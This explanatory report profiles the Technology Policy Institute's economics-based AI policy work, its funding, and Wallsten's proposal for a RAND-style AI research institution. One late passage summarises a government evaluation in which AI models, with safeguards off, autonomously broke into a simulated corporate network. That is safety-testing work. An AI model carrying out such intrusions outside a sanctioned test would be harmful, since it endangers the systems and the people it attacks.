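# The Technology Policy Institute and its economic analysis of AI policy

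## The institute's origins, economic method and funding

The Technology Policy Institute (TPI) is a think tank in Washington, DC, that studies the economics of innovation and of regulating new technology. It had seven employees in 2022, according to Cause IQ's *Technology Policy Institute (TPI)*, a profile that draws on tax filings. Its economists became known for their work on broadband subsidies, radio spectrum (the frequencies that governments assign to phones, satellites and Wi-Fi), online privacy and antitrust, and have since begun to study artificial intelligence as well.

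The institute's scholars publish under their own names, and its main paper on AI governance represents only its author's views. But they share a way of reasoning about regulation that predates their interest in AI, and they share funders, many of them companies with a stake in the rules being studied. Both affect how much weight a reader should give their conclusions about AI.

### Founding and leadership

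Garland McCoy founded TPI in 2007 under the name iGrowthGlobal, though the credit often goes to Thomas Lenard and Scott Wallsten, the two economists who have led it for nearly all of its life. The Technology Policy Institute's *Lenard Named President of iGrowthGlobal* (2007), dated November 5, announced that Lenard had succeeded McCoy as president and that McCoy had become "founder and chief development officer". Lenard said he was "thrilled to be joining" McCoy and the chairman, Raymond Gifford, which suggests that he was joining an existing organisation. iGrowthGlobal became the Technology Policy Institute on April 28, 2008, and the renaming notice (Technology Policy Institute, 2008) again listed McCoy as founder, with Lenard as president and Wallsten as vice president for research.

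The mistake is easy to understand. Wallsten became president on September 1, 2016, and in the Technology Policy Institute's *Scott Wallsten Named TPI President* (2016) he praised Lenard's work "in creating TPI". By then Lenard had run the institute for nine years, and Wallsten had been there since the start. McCoy began the organisation, but the research people now associate with it owes more to Lenard and Wallsten.

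Lenard and Wallsten both came to the Technology Policy Institute (TPI) through the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a market-oriented Washington think tank that worked on digital policy. Lenard had been its acting president and head of research, and Wallsten had directed its communications policy studies. Before that, Lenard held senior economics posts at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Office of Management and Budget and the Council on Wage and Price Stability. *Thomas M. Lenard*, a TPI staff biography, lists among his books one on deregulating electricity and another titled *Net Neutrality or Net Neutering*. Wallsten had worked at the World Bank, on the staff of the President's Council of Economic Advisers, and at a regulatory studies centre run jointly by the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution. He had also been economics director for the Federal Communications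 Commission (FCC)'s National Broadband Plan. Both had made careers in the economic review of regulation, and TPI adopted the method used in that field.

The Technology Policy Institute's staff page, *Meet the team behind TPI*, now lists Lenard as senior fellow and president emeritus. Sarah Oh Lam and Ioannis Kessides are also senior fellows, Bob Hahn is distinguished senior fellow, and eight more scholars hold adjunct, university or visiting fellowships. Jane Creel runs finance and operations, and Nathaniel Lovin is lead programmer and senior research analyst. The 2024 tax filing, as reproduced in Grantable's *Technology Policy Institute*, lists Wallsten, Lenard, Bryan Tramont, Laura Martin and Madura Wijewardena as board members. It reports pay of $250,000 for Wallsten, $127,155 for Creel and $102,500 for Lenard, and none for the three outside directors.

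The institute's subject matter has changed over time. iGrowthGlobal intended to study developing countries, and to cover electricity as well as communications. Energy was still part of the mission in 2008. The current mission statement omits it, though data centres have made it a topic again. AI remains a modest share of the institute's work. In the second half of 2026, the topic index on its website listed 53 items on AI, 401 on broadband and 193 on antitrust and competition.

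### The market-failure principle and the cost-benefit test

In 2008 the Technology Policy Institute (TPI) committed itself to the principle that government should intervene in digital markets only where they have failed, and only with a remedy that will "demonstrably improve society's well-being". TPI's *Our Mission* still uses the same wording.

A market failure is a situation in which private choices leave society worse off than it could be. The textbook case is a firm that does not bear the harm it causes, such as a factory that pollutes a river or an AI developer whose product helps a thief empty someone's bank account. On TPI's principle, finding a market failure is necessary but not sufficient to justify intervention, because the remedy may cost more than the problem. Part of that cost is compliance cost, meaning the staff, audits, paperwork and delay that a firm takes on to meet a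 rule. Another part, which is harder to see, is the loss of products that firms would otherwise have built.

The second half of the principle amounts to a cost-benefit test, under which government should act only if a measure's expected benefits exceed its expected costs. For a rule that makes a disaster less likely, the expected yearly benefit is the reduction in the disaster's yearly probability multiplied by the harm the disaster would do.

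As a hypothetical example, suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and addresses a harm of $50 billion. If the rule cuts the yearly chance of that harm by 0.5 percentage points, the expected gain is 0.005 × $50 billion, or $250 million a year, and the rule passes because the gain exceeds the cost. If it cuts the chance by only 0.3 points, the gain is $150 million and the rule fails. The rule breaks even at 0.4 points, which is the yearly cost divided by the harm.

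The verdict therefore depends on a very small difference in risk. A cut of 0.5 points means one disaster averted every 200 years on average, and a cut of 0.3 points means one every 333 years. Analysts can estimate such figures for car crashes or drug side effects from counts of past cases, but for a technology a few years old they have to rely on judgement. The verdict may then depend on which expert the agency asks. If one puts the cut at 0.1 points and another at a full point, the expected gain ranges from $50 million to $500 million.

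Economists usually reply, fairly, that officials assume a number even if they don't write it down. An official who rejects the rule is acting as if the cut were smaller than 0.4 points, just as one who adopts it is acting as if the cut were larger. It is better to publish the break-even figure and argue about whether the actual cut is larger or smaller, because this makes the disagreement public, even though it does not resolve it.

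TPI's own wording also contains a tension. An analyst who works with expected values will count an uncertain benefit at its best estimate, while one who insists that a remedy "demonstrably" help may count it at zero until somebody proves it. The two can reach opposite conclusions about the same rule from the same evidence. The strict reading puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the rule, so where evidence is thin the default is to leave the market alone. People who favour precaution would reverse that default, at least for the gravest harms.

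The break-even test is also less useful when the possible harm is very large. If the harm in the illustration is $5 trillion instead of $50 billion, the break-even cut in annual risk falls to 0.004 percentage points, or one averted disaster in 25,000 years. Almost any rule then passes for those who accept the premise, and sceptics will answer that an analyst can justify anything by imagining a big enough catastrophe. Economists can usefully ask for evidence that the particular rule would reduce the risk at all, but they can't derive the size of an unprecedented loss from data.

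The simple calculation also gives a $50 billion loss the same weight whether or not a country can repair it. Analysts usually correct for this by adding an option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open while better information arrives. The version of the rule that failed had a gain of $150 million. If it also prevents an irreversible step, and analysts value that flexibility at $60 million a year, the total rises to $210 million and the rule passes, although the $60 million is another estimate.

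The test adds up dollars without regard to whose they are, so a rule can pass while one group bears all the losses. The traditional defence is that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but critics point out that the losers seldom receive that compensation. Some economists would leave redistribution to taxes and benefits, where governments can do it more cheaply. Others weight the dollars so that a loss to a poor household counts for more than the same loss to a rich one. With a weight of 1.5 on the potential victims, the $150 million gain becomes $225 million and the failing rule passes again.

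These repairs are fairly ordinary, and an economist who accepts TPI's principle can use all of them. But they mean that the principle alone settles few disputes about AI. Much depends on the estimates an author uses and on how much proof the author requires before counting a benefit.

### The Aspen Forum and the podcast

TPI's best-known event is the Aspen Forum, a conference in the Colorado resort town. It has brought together people from government, industry and universities since 2010, according to the institute's *TPI Aspen Forum*. It now lasts three days and includes panels, keynote speeches, working groups and interviews on stage. The Forum will not take place in 2027 because the county is rebuilding the airport's runway, and the next one is due in August 2028.

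The Technology Policy Institute's *FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson Sits Down with CNBC's Brian Sullivan* (2026) lists the first speakers announced for the 2026 line-up: Ferguson, FCC commissioners Anna Gomez and Olivia Trusty, investor Anjney Midha, and professors Shane Greenstein of Harvard and Severin Borenstein of Berkeley. Greenstein's subject was the economics of the AI build-out, and Borenstein's was the electricity it uses. Ferguson's interviewer was CNBC journalist Brian Sullivan. TPI promised conversations with "the people setting the technology policy agenda", which accurately describes at least the regulators.

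Registration fees have not covered the Forum's cost. In 2013, when the Forum ran for two days, TPI spent $126,110 on it and took in $51,466 from conference registrations over the whole year. TPI's only other income was contributions, so donors must have paid for most of the event.

The podcast, *Two Think Minimum*, is more modest and lets guests talk at length. One recent guest was Gordon Crovitz, chief executive of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Other recent items on the Technology Policy Institute's home page feature the economist Jason Furman, on AI writing an economics paper, and the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, on whether courts can deal with AI harms before regulators do. The podcast and the Forum give the institute an audience and a wide circle of contacts, but they don't produce research as a working paper does, and guests speak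 for themselves rather than for the institute.

### Who pays for the work

TPI relies mainly on contributions, which made up $2,040,900 of its $2,108,472 in revenue in 2022, or about 97%, according to Cause IQ. The totals for other years come from Siviq's *Technology Policy Institute*, which reproduces data from the tax returns and has no entry for 2018.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit |
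|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $1,381,263 | $1,247,083 | $134,180 |
| 2012 | $1,413,888 | $1,276,237 | $137,651 |
| 2013 | $1,331,466 | $1,340,926 | −$9,460 |
| 2014 | $1,187,011 | $1,405,306 | −$218,295 |
| 2015 | $1,478,840 | $1,378,370 | $100,470 |
| 2016 | $1,440,064 | $1,360,606 | $79,458 |
| 2017 | $1,983,579 | $1,488,099 | $495,480 |
| 2019 | $2,003,794 | $1,875,585 | $128,209 |
| 2020 | $1,673,496 | $1,833,431 | −$159,935 |
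| 2021 | $1,497,340 | $1,915,420 | −$418,080 |
| 2022 | $2,108,472 | $1,691,307 | $417,165 |
| 2023 | $1,681,321 | $1,791,692 | −$110,371 |
| 2024 | $1,983,651 | $1,703,058 | $280,593 |

TPI's income varies a good deal from year to year, and it ran a deficit in five of these thirteen years. It has no large endowment, so it has to keep its donors. In its 2013 return, it described a policy of holding at least a year's programme expenses in reserve in case contributions stopped. At the end of 2024, its net assets were $1.33 million, enough for roughly nine months of total spending.

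TPI's donors are easier to identify than those of most think tanks because it files its tax return as a private foundation, on Form 990-PF. American law lets most charities black out contributors' names in the public copy of their returns, but private foundations can't. TPI's schedule of large donors is therefore public, including the amounts they gave.

All nineteen entries in the schedule for 2013 are companies or trade associations. Nine are from telecoms and cable (AT&T, Comcast, Verizon, T-Mobile, Telefónica, Time Warner Cable, LightSquared and the industry associations for wireless and for cable). Seven are internet, software and hardware companies (Amazon, Facebook, Google, Yahoo, Intel, Intuit and Motorola Mobility). The other three are Disney, Time Warner and the credit-data company Experian. Comcast gave $200,000, nearly a sixth of that year's $1.28 million in contributions, while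 AT&T gave $50,000 and Amazon $25,000.

Donors' records show some of TPI's funding in later years. Cause IQ lists a $200,000 grant from NCTA, the cable industry's association, as general support for 2022, and a $25,000 grant from NetChoice, which represents online businesses. The film studios' association gave $50,000 in each of four tax years between 2020 and 2024, according to OpenGrants' *Grants paid by Motion Picture Association Inc* (2026). Kindora's *Mywirelessorg* shows $25,000 in both 2024 and 2025 from MyWireless.org, a Washington funder of telecoms and free-market policy groups. Nearly all of this money was general support, not tied to a particular study. TPI was one of many grantees. MyWireless.org gave Brookings twice as much in the same two years, and the film association gave the Hudson Institute the same amounts as TPI.

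The donors most relevant to AI policy on the 2013 list are Google, Amazon and Facebook (now Meta), which have all since started building large AI models. The institute's staff page also lists two "Google Fellows". The donor list is too old to establish what these companies give today, but it shows that they funded the institute before the AI debate began.

Critics of such funding think it buys influence as well as research. The Tech Transparency Project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* argues that Google, Facebook and Amazon pay for think tanks and advocacy groups that often "amplify the tech giants' views", and that the public frequently can't tell who has taken the money. The complaint about disclosure has less force against an organisation whose donor schedule is open to inspection, although few readers of a policy paper will look up a tax return. The charge of influence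 is a general one, and the payments alone don't prove it in TPI's case. TPI describes its research as independent and rigorous.

The donors' interests also conflict. Cable companies and internet platforms fought each other for years over net neutrality, and film studios and search engines have long disagreed over copyright, so TPI could hardly side with all of its donors. They do share an interest in a high bar for new regulation, which TPI's founding principle sets. Donors are therefore most likely to exert influence through their choice of whom to fund. Lenard and Wallsten had worked in this tradition before they joined TPI, so its funding need not explain their opinions. Companies can support economists whose method tends to suit them, and this funding then determines which economists have a staff and a conference in Aspen. This is an inference from the pattern of giving, and no document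 records a donor shaping a finding. Wallsten himself has argued that a research body is weaker when it takes funding from the companies it studies.

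## State bills, federal AI policy and the proposed research institution

Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, separates rules for particular uses of AI from decisions about how companies build frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time). Application rules cover problems such as deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination and the safety of AI in healthcare. He thinks legislators mostly have the tools for these, because they can adapt existing law on drugs, financial products, vehicles and consumer safety. Development governance affects who builds frontier AI and how fast. He argues that nobody yet has the analysis to tell good development rules from bad ones.

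The line between regulating how AI is used and regulating how it is developed is blurry. If a state makes developers liable for fraud that customers commit with their models, it is regulating a use, but the developers will probably respond by changing how they train the models. Wallsten calls AI "omni-use" because a user can move from a helpful purpose to a harmful one within a conversation. His distinction is more useful for identifying where evidence is missing than for classifying bills.

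### SB 1047 and the cost of state rules

The best-known state attempt to govern AI development is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. The developer would then have had to undergo yearly outside audits and report safety incidents promptly. The bill aimed to prevent mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue developers whose violations caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

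TPI's scholars seem to have written very little about SB 1047. Wallsten gives the bill one sentence, in a list of attempts to govern AI development that ended in a veto, a repeal or a retreat. The list also includes President Biden's executive order on AI and the international AI safety summits. It omits SB 53, a narrower law that SB 1047 led to. California enacted SB 53 a year after the veto, and it requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

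None of the AI items that the Technology Policy Institute listed from September 2024 to July 2025, and none of its blog posts from February to May 2026, has a title about a state AI law. Its scholars also do not appear to have estimated the compliance cost of any AI law, which is surprising for an institute founded on a cost-benefit test.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU's AI Act estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The assessment multiplied the estimated hours for each task the Act would create by a wage, so it includes staff time but leaves out delay and the products that a firm decides not to launch. It also concerns rules for applications,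 such as hiring software, and is of little use for estimating what SB 1047 would have cost.

Such costs burden small firms more, according to Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. On *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025), a Technology Policy Institute podcast episode, he described start-ups with one lawyer or none, where complying with a complicated rule takes people away from building and selling the product. He wanted legislators to target harmful uses of AI rather than model development, chiefly by giving enforcers the staff and technical knowledge to apply the fraud, civil rights and antitrust laws that already cover AI. Perault spoke for an investor in AI companies, not for TPI, though Wallsten thanked him for comments on the March 2026 paper.

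The argument about small firms doesn't fit SB 1047 very well. Few start-ups spend $100 million on training one model, so the bill would have applied mainly to large companies. Start-ups that build on other firms' models could still have suffered if those firms raised prices or stopped releasing their models openly. But compliance cost is a stronger objection to broad application rules, which apply to anyone who sells the product, than to development rules with a high threshold. Perault's preference for enforcing existing laws avoids the problem only if those laws are adequate.

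### Preemption and the patchwork

Many critics of state AI laws want preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Adam Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee that Congress should promptly set a national AI framework. The International Center for Law & Economics has a more specific plan, which would override state laws on the design, development, training and validation of AI models but leave states free to enforce general laws, such as those on consumer protection. That division closely resembles Wallsten's.

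The practical case is that a lab does not train a separate model for each state, so one state's rule may change the AI that people use in the others, according to an article in Lawfare. Perault similarly complained that start-ups face different standards in Texas, New York, Florida and California.

TPI's closest contribution is about antitrust. In *Golden State Antitrust Warriors* (April 2026), Jonathan Nuechterlein, a nonresident senior fellow and former general counsel of the FTC, argues against a California bill that would depart from federal competition law. Under federal law, for example, a large firm's low prices are illegal only if they are below its costs and it could later recoup the losses by charging monopoly prices. The bill would drop both conditions, and Nuechterlein expects that firms would charge consumers more to avoid being sued. He argues that national firms tend to follow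 the strictest state's rules everywhere, so California would in effect set the rules for the whole country. He thinks court challenges would probably fail and that Congress should fix the problem.

Nuechterlein's point about the strictest state, though not made about AI laws, partly undercuts the complaint that they form a patchwork. A company that adopts the strictest standard nationwide has only one standard to meet. States have also copied each other. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers, in December 2025, she presented it as building on California's framework and creating a common benchmark. Many other state AI laws deal with narrow matters such as deepfakes or government use and don't regulate model training. Counts of state bills therefore exaggerate the burden on developers, though a small firm selling hiring or health software in many states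 may still face real differences between their laws.

The better argument for preemption is therefore that voters in other states have no say over California's rules. Whether that justifies a federal override depends on what would replace the state rules. If Congress bars state rules on AI development and passes none of its own, there will be no such rules in any state.

Preemption would also remove a source of evidence. On the podcast, Wallsten said that differences between states are already a kind of experiment, and asked what researchers should measure. Perault had no good answer, and complained that legislators rarely include a way to track a law's effects. The Technology Policy Institute wants governments to measure before they act, so it has some reason to support letting a few states legislate first, provided that somebody collects the data.

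### Advice to Washington

TPI's scholars have paid more attention to federal policy. In *Tech Policy Recommendations for the Next Administration*, Wallsten, Lam and Lenard (2024) advised the incoming government to gather evidence before regulating AI. They wanted agencies to track outcomes, particularly bias and other identifiable harms, and to avoid precautionary rules against undemonstrated harms. They also recommended that government use AI to become more efficient, with clear limits on surveillance, and that antitrust enforcers avoid slowing AI innovation.

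The advice works best for harms that show up in data, like biased lending decisions. It is little help against a rare and very large harm, which will already have happened by the time anyone can demonstrate it.

In March 2025 Wallsten, Lam and Nathaniel Lovin filed comments with the White House science office on its planned AI Action Plan. Lam and Lovin then published *Does Agentic AI Require New Policy Frameworks?* (2025) in PYMNTS's *TechREG Chronicle June 2025* (2025), a journal issue devoted to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks and make decisions on their own. The article considers whether policy frameworks written for earlier systems are adequate for agents. It examines networks of agents that work together without a human watching in real time, and discusses the debate over open-source and proprietary models.

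By March 2026 Wallsten was more worried about the lack of a plan than about premature rules. The White House had just published a four-page framework for AI legislation. It covered child safety, fraud, energy costs, copyright and preemption, opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and proposed to shield developers from liability when others misuse their models. It contained nothing on the development of frontier AI. Wallsten replied in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* that the government was constantly making decisions about development.

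Export controls on chips affect which countries and companies can train advanced models. Permits for data centres, subsidies for chip factories and energy policy affect where and how fast companies build. The administration had also given the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models, a new name and mission. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Wallsten took no side on the merits, but thought every other developer would draw conclusions about which safety commitments could survive political pressure. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, by two votes to one.

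Wallsten accepts that each decision may be right, but he objects that different officials made them under different pressures and that nobody can say whether they make sense together. This is persuasive, although he defines governance very broadly. If a data centre permit counts, immigration rules or the tax treatment of research might too, and no government could then avoid governing AI development. His observation still undermines the claim that Washington is leaving development to the market.

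### A RAND for AI

Wallsten proposes a new research institution modelled loosely on the RAND Corporation, the non-profit that became a centre of American nuclear strategy after 1948. Over about fifteen years, RAND and researchers associated with it worked out ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack). According to Wallsten, these ideas made later agreements on nuclear weapons possible. People who discuss AI lack a comparable shared vocabulary. Wallsten counts at least four meanings of "AI safety": making systems pursue the intended goals, testing for dangerous capabilities, making deployed products reliable, and designing institutions to govern development.

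He compares how people responded to a new strategic problem, not the size of the danger, and he acknowledges that RAND's faith in rational behaviour contributed to disastrous misjudgements in Vietnam. Nuclear strategy also dealt mainly with two powers that could roughly observe each other's arsenals, whereas AI involves dozens of states and thousands of companies whose capabilities are hard to see. No one can know whether the same ideas would have emerged without RAND, which is a serious gap in an argument that rests on one historical case.

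The institution would have ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers, and 20 to 30 visitors a year. Wallsten would put it well away from Washington and let the scholars choose their own projects. Its budget would be $11.62 million a year.

| Part of the budget | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Scholars, visitors and data | $4.80 million |
| Editing, events and contact with policymakers | $1.57 million |
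| Leadership and administration | $2.45 million |
| Premises, travel, benefits and reserve | $2.80 million |

The institution would first define the problems precisely enough for people to disagree about the same thing. It would then study more practical questions, such as whether monitoring cloud computing, chip sales and electricity use could verify compliance with part of an agreement, even though satellites can't inspect training runs. It would also study when competition between developers makes AI safer, for example because more people look for flaws, and when export controls or safety rules backfire. Rules on development may not be able to prevent some risks, such as small groups misusing widely available models, so the scholars would study how to detect and defend against them. The institution would publish formal models of AI competition, scenarios for regulators, studies of governance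 failures, and a yearly assessment of whether companies' safety frameworks change what the companies do.

Wallsten has some reason to doubt that companies will regulate themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a categorical promise not to train models beyond certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards, citing competitive pressure.

The scholars would not need proprietary models or training data. Wallsten compares them to RAND's strategists, who did not need enriched uranium to develop deterrence theory. Most of the agenda can proceed without such access, and not depending on the labs' goodwill is an advantage. The yearly assessment is harder without it. Outsiders can read a safety framework and watch a product launch, but they may never learn that a company delayed a model or overruled its safety staff unless an insider discloses it.

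Wallsten wants AI companies to provide most of the institution's funding. An endowment of $250 million would yield $12.5 million a year at a 5% draw. He wants the gift to be irrevocable, with no board seats or vetoes for donors, so that the companies could not punish an unwelcome finding. An appendix suggests combining a smaller endowment with foundation grants, government research grants and membership fees.

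The proposal's weak point is how the institution would get started. Wallsten cites research showing that founders have the most influence over an institution when they create it, yet he expects two or three AI companies to be among the first funders. He would also raise the endowment during the first two years, using early research to attract donors. During those years, the scholars would know that their future depended on pleasing the companies they studied.

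He proposes that the founders revise or abandon the design if, after five years, the research has not informed a single policy decision, regulatory design or corporate governance choice. Under his phased budget, they would have spent $35 million to $47 million by then, and the institution would have only just reached full size. The test is easy to pass, since it requires only one decision in five years and "informed" is easy to claim, so he adds that the reviewers should have no stake in the institution's survival. An irrevocable endowment makes the test harder to enforce, because a failing institution would still have its income.

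Wallsten named no donor, host or director for the proposed institution in the paper, and wrote that "The investment has not been made." The paper records comments he received before publication from Perault and several economists, including Tyler Cowen, Joshua Gans and Catherine Tucker.

### Objections and replies

Wallsten devotes a section to reasons he might be wrong. Regulation may favour large incumbents that can afford to comply, and it may slow the experiments through which developers learn to make AI safer. Strict rules could also drive development into less open channels, and weak rules could let dangerous models spread. Wallsten accepts that all this is possible, but he replies that someone has to find out when rules help and when they hurt, and that the institution could conclude against regulation.

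Another objection Wallsten considers is that AI may be impossible to control without controlling computing in general. He uses export controls as an example. At least $1 billion of restricted chips reached China despite the controls, at black-market premiums of 50%, and more efficient algorithms keep reducing the computing power a developer needs. He answers that the controls still raise costs and gain time, but calls them stopgaps, like the improvised nuclear postures of the early 1950s.

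Some scholars would adapt institutions that already work, such as the bodies that certify aircraft and ships. He concedes that if they are right, his proposal would be "not merely premature but misdirected". He replies that nobody understands the competition between AI developers well enough to know which institution to copy, but admits that this premise is open to dispute. The scholars' objection is probably the most damaging one, because regulators could learn a good deal by trying an adapted system.

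Others prefer a network of overlapping bodies to a single new one. Wallsten says such a network would need shared concepts to coordinate, and that the proposed institution would supply them. He argues for one research institution rather than several on the grounds that there are too few qualified people to staff several, and that ideas about nuclear strategy were developed mainly in one place before they spread.

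Finally, there may be no well-defined problem to solve. Order on the internet came from technical standards, markets and piecemeal laws, without a strategy designed in advance. Wallsten points out that democracies have spent two decades trying to correct the failures of that approach. He then relies on expected value, arguing that an unnecessary institution would waste about $12 million a year, while lacking a necessary one could cost far more. Over ten years, the institution would cost $120 million. To justify that spending, it would have to reduce the probability of a $50 billion mistake by only 0.24 percentage points. This is a reasonable case for a cheap bet, but it has the usual weakness of break-even tests for very large harms, and it would equally support more money for existing groups.

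### The cost of waiting

Wallsten cites a model by the economist Steven Callander that raises a problem for him. It treats the regulation of a new industry as a race between policymakers' learning and the industry's growing political power. Policymakers start with too little knowledge to write good rules. If they wait, they learn more, but the industry gains the power to bend the rules in its own favour, which leaves governments less able to act on what they have learned.

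Wallsten expects foundational research to take a decade or more. Callander's model implies that if lawmakers waited that long, they would face a much stronger industry. Wallsten partly answers this by arguing that bad early rules are also hard to undo, because investment and talent organise around them. He doesn't estimate which danger is greater or ask governments to suspend all action until the research is done, but the 2024 recommendations, which he co-wrote, put evidence before regulation.

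Temporary rules might reconcile the two positions, since legislators would have to reconsider them when better evidence arrived. Wallsten and colleagues recommend expiry dates for industrial policy programmes. But Wallsten titled a February 2026 blog post "Why Policy Experiments Never End" and subtitled it "Constituencies Form Faster Than Evidence", so he may doubt that such rules would lapse. Callander's case against waiting is also that constituencies form faster than evidence.

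His account of the UK's AI Security Institute is less convincing now than when he wrote it. He cites the institute as evidence that government bodies are politically fragile. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, which he took as a sign of a narrower scope, and he describes it and its American counterpart as having "already degraded". Yet on December 1, 2026 the British institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on its hardest simulated company network. Both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, which ran with their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and had extra initial access because of a setup error. Even so, the evaluation was demanding technical work, and the institute published it nearly two years after the renaming.

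A cyber test fits a narrower focus on security, so Wallsten may be right about the British institute's scope. But a narrower mandate does not mean less ability, and his own appendix credits the institute with "serious technical capacity". He could also argue that the test measures what a model can do, whereas his scholars would study whether rules hold when companies find them inconvenient. That argument leaves the case for his institution intact, but it does not justify ruling out government as a home for serious AI research. The American body's change of mission remains his better example of political fragility.

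## Studies of AI in jobs, research and public comments

Gathering the evidence on AI governance that Wallsten has called for would take years and millions of dollars. In the meantime, he and Nathaniel Lovin have used mostly public data to run smaller studies of who uses AI at work and what it replaces. These studies don't cover frontier AI development, but they show how TPI's scholars handle evidence they gather themselves.

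### AI use by occupation

Raw counts of AI use favour large occupations. If programmers account for a quarter of all conversations with a chatbot, they may rely on it heavily, or there may just be a lot of programmers. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation*, a post from November 2025, Wallsten tried to tell these apart by adjusting for the size of each occupation:

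AI intensity = share of AI use ÷ share of employment

A score of 1 means that an occupation uses AI in proportion to its size. The usage data came from Anthropic, which sorted American conversations with its Claude chatbot in August 2025 by work task. The employment figures were the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2024 counts.

Computer workers accounted for 25.7% of Claude use and 7.7% of employment, so their score is 25.7 ÷ 7.7, or 3.3. Writers and media workers accounted for 6.8% of use but about 0.5% of employment. Their score is 12.3 using Wallsten's more exact shares, or 13.6 using these rounded ones. Adjusting for employment moves computer workers from first place to tenth and puts writers and media workers first. Doctors, nurses and similar practitioners fall furthest among the heavier users.

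| Occupation group | Share of Claude use | Share of employment | AI intensity | Rank by use | Rank by intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer workers | 25.7% | 7.7% | 3.3 | 1 | 10 |
| Writers and media workers | 6.8% | 0.5% | 12.3 | 2 | 1 |
| University and college teachers | 4.8% | 0.9% | 5.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Health practitioners | 2.1% | 9.4% | 0.2 | 9 | 42 |

Wallsten concluded that AI's economic footprint was "deep but narrow". The highest-scoring occupations employ perhaps 5% to 7% of American workers, many of them already well paid, so he expected the productivity gains and the disruption to fall mainly on these workers.

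The main weakness is that Anthropic sorted conversations by task, not by the user's job. When a sales manager asks Claude to polish a speech, the conversation can count as writing and raise the score for writers. The writers' score of 12.3 may therefore reflect general demand for help with writing more than use by professional writers. Agricultural workers score 2.8 and engineers only 0.6, probably not because of farmhands' own use; some of the agricultural conversations may come from people with gardens.

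Another problem Wallsten discusses is Claude's small share of the chatbot market, about 1% by one measure, compared with 80% for ChatGPT. He suspects that programmers score low because they use specialised coding tools instead of a chatbot. He still considers the results "broadly accurate" outside software, unless some occupations strongly prefer a rival to Claude.

Yin (2026) gives reason to doubt Wallsten's confidence in data from a single platform. Changing only the AI platform that supplied the usage data altered an estimate of employment effects since ChatGPT's release by a factor of 1.9. Consumer and business data from the same company gave effects in opposite directions. Reweighting the data to match actual employment shrank the estimates by between 42% and 93%, which supports Wallsten's decision to adjust for workforce size.

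Surveys avoid the problem because they ask workers what their job is. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% of occupations do at least half use it. Its researchers call adoption widespread but shallow, almost the reverse of Wallsten's phrase. Both descriptions could be right, since a survey counts someone who asks one question a week as a user, while chat logs give more weight to heavy users. But the survey is the better guide to which workers have taken up AI, and it is about a year newer.

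### Research assistants in economics papers

Economists have long relied on research assistants to clean data, write code and run first estimates, all of which AI can now do. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, counted how often authors thanked a research assistant, because he could not observe who had hired one. His sample was all 11,718 working papers issued from 2018 through October 2026 by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulates new research by many leading economists. He used language models to read the acknowledgments and record whether the authors thanked a human for research assistance and whether they said they had used AI.

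About 40% of papers credited an assistant before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 37% did afterwards, though the size of the fall depends on the comparison used.

| Comparison | Fall in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All papers, against 2018 and 2019 only | About 2.5 | 0.04 |
| The same, corrected for credits added in later revisions | About 2 | 0.08 |
| Holding field, team size and revision fixed | 3.3 | Below 0.001 |
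| The same, comparing authors with themselves | 4.1 | Below 0.001 |

A p-value of 0.08 means that if nothing had changed, a fall at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The estimates that leave out 2020 to 2022 are the weakest. Credits peaked in 2021 and 2022, perhaps because economists produced more during the pandemic and needed more help, so part of the later decline may be a return to normal.

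Comparing the same authors over time is more persuasive because it rules out a change in who publishes with NBER. But these authors may have become less inclined to thank assistants they still employ, or may now call them "predoctoral fellows". Wallsten checked the second possibility by also counting predoctoral and research fellows, and the decline barely changed.

Credits generally did not fall most where authors report using AI, though one would expect that pattern if AI caused the decline. Among asset-pricing papers, the share crediting an assistant in 2025 and 2026 was 10 percentage points below its earlier level. Of NBER's 20 programs, only asset pricing had a fall that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing all 20. Yet no authors reported using AI in a 2026 asset-pricing paper. Finance economists may be using it without saying so, or something else may be reducing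 the credits.

NBER's series on statistical methods fits the AI explanation better. Between 29% and 52% of its papers credited an assistant in each year up to 2025, but only 2 of 28 did in 2026, while 8 disclosed using AI. However, Wallsten found this after looking through every program, and 28 papers is a small sample. The same authors also credited assistants on 39% of their other NBER papers that year, so they had not stopped using human help.

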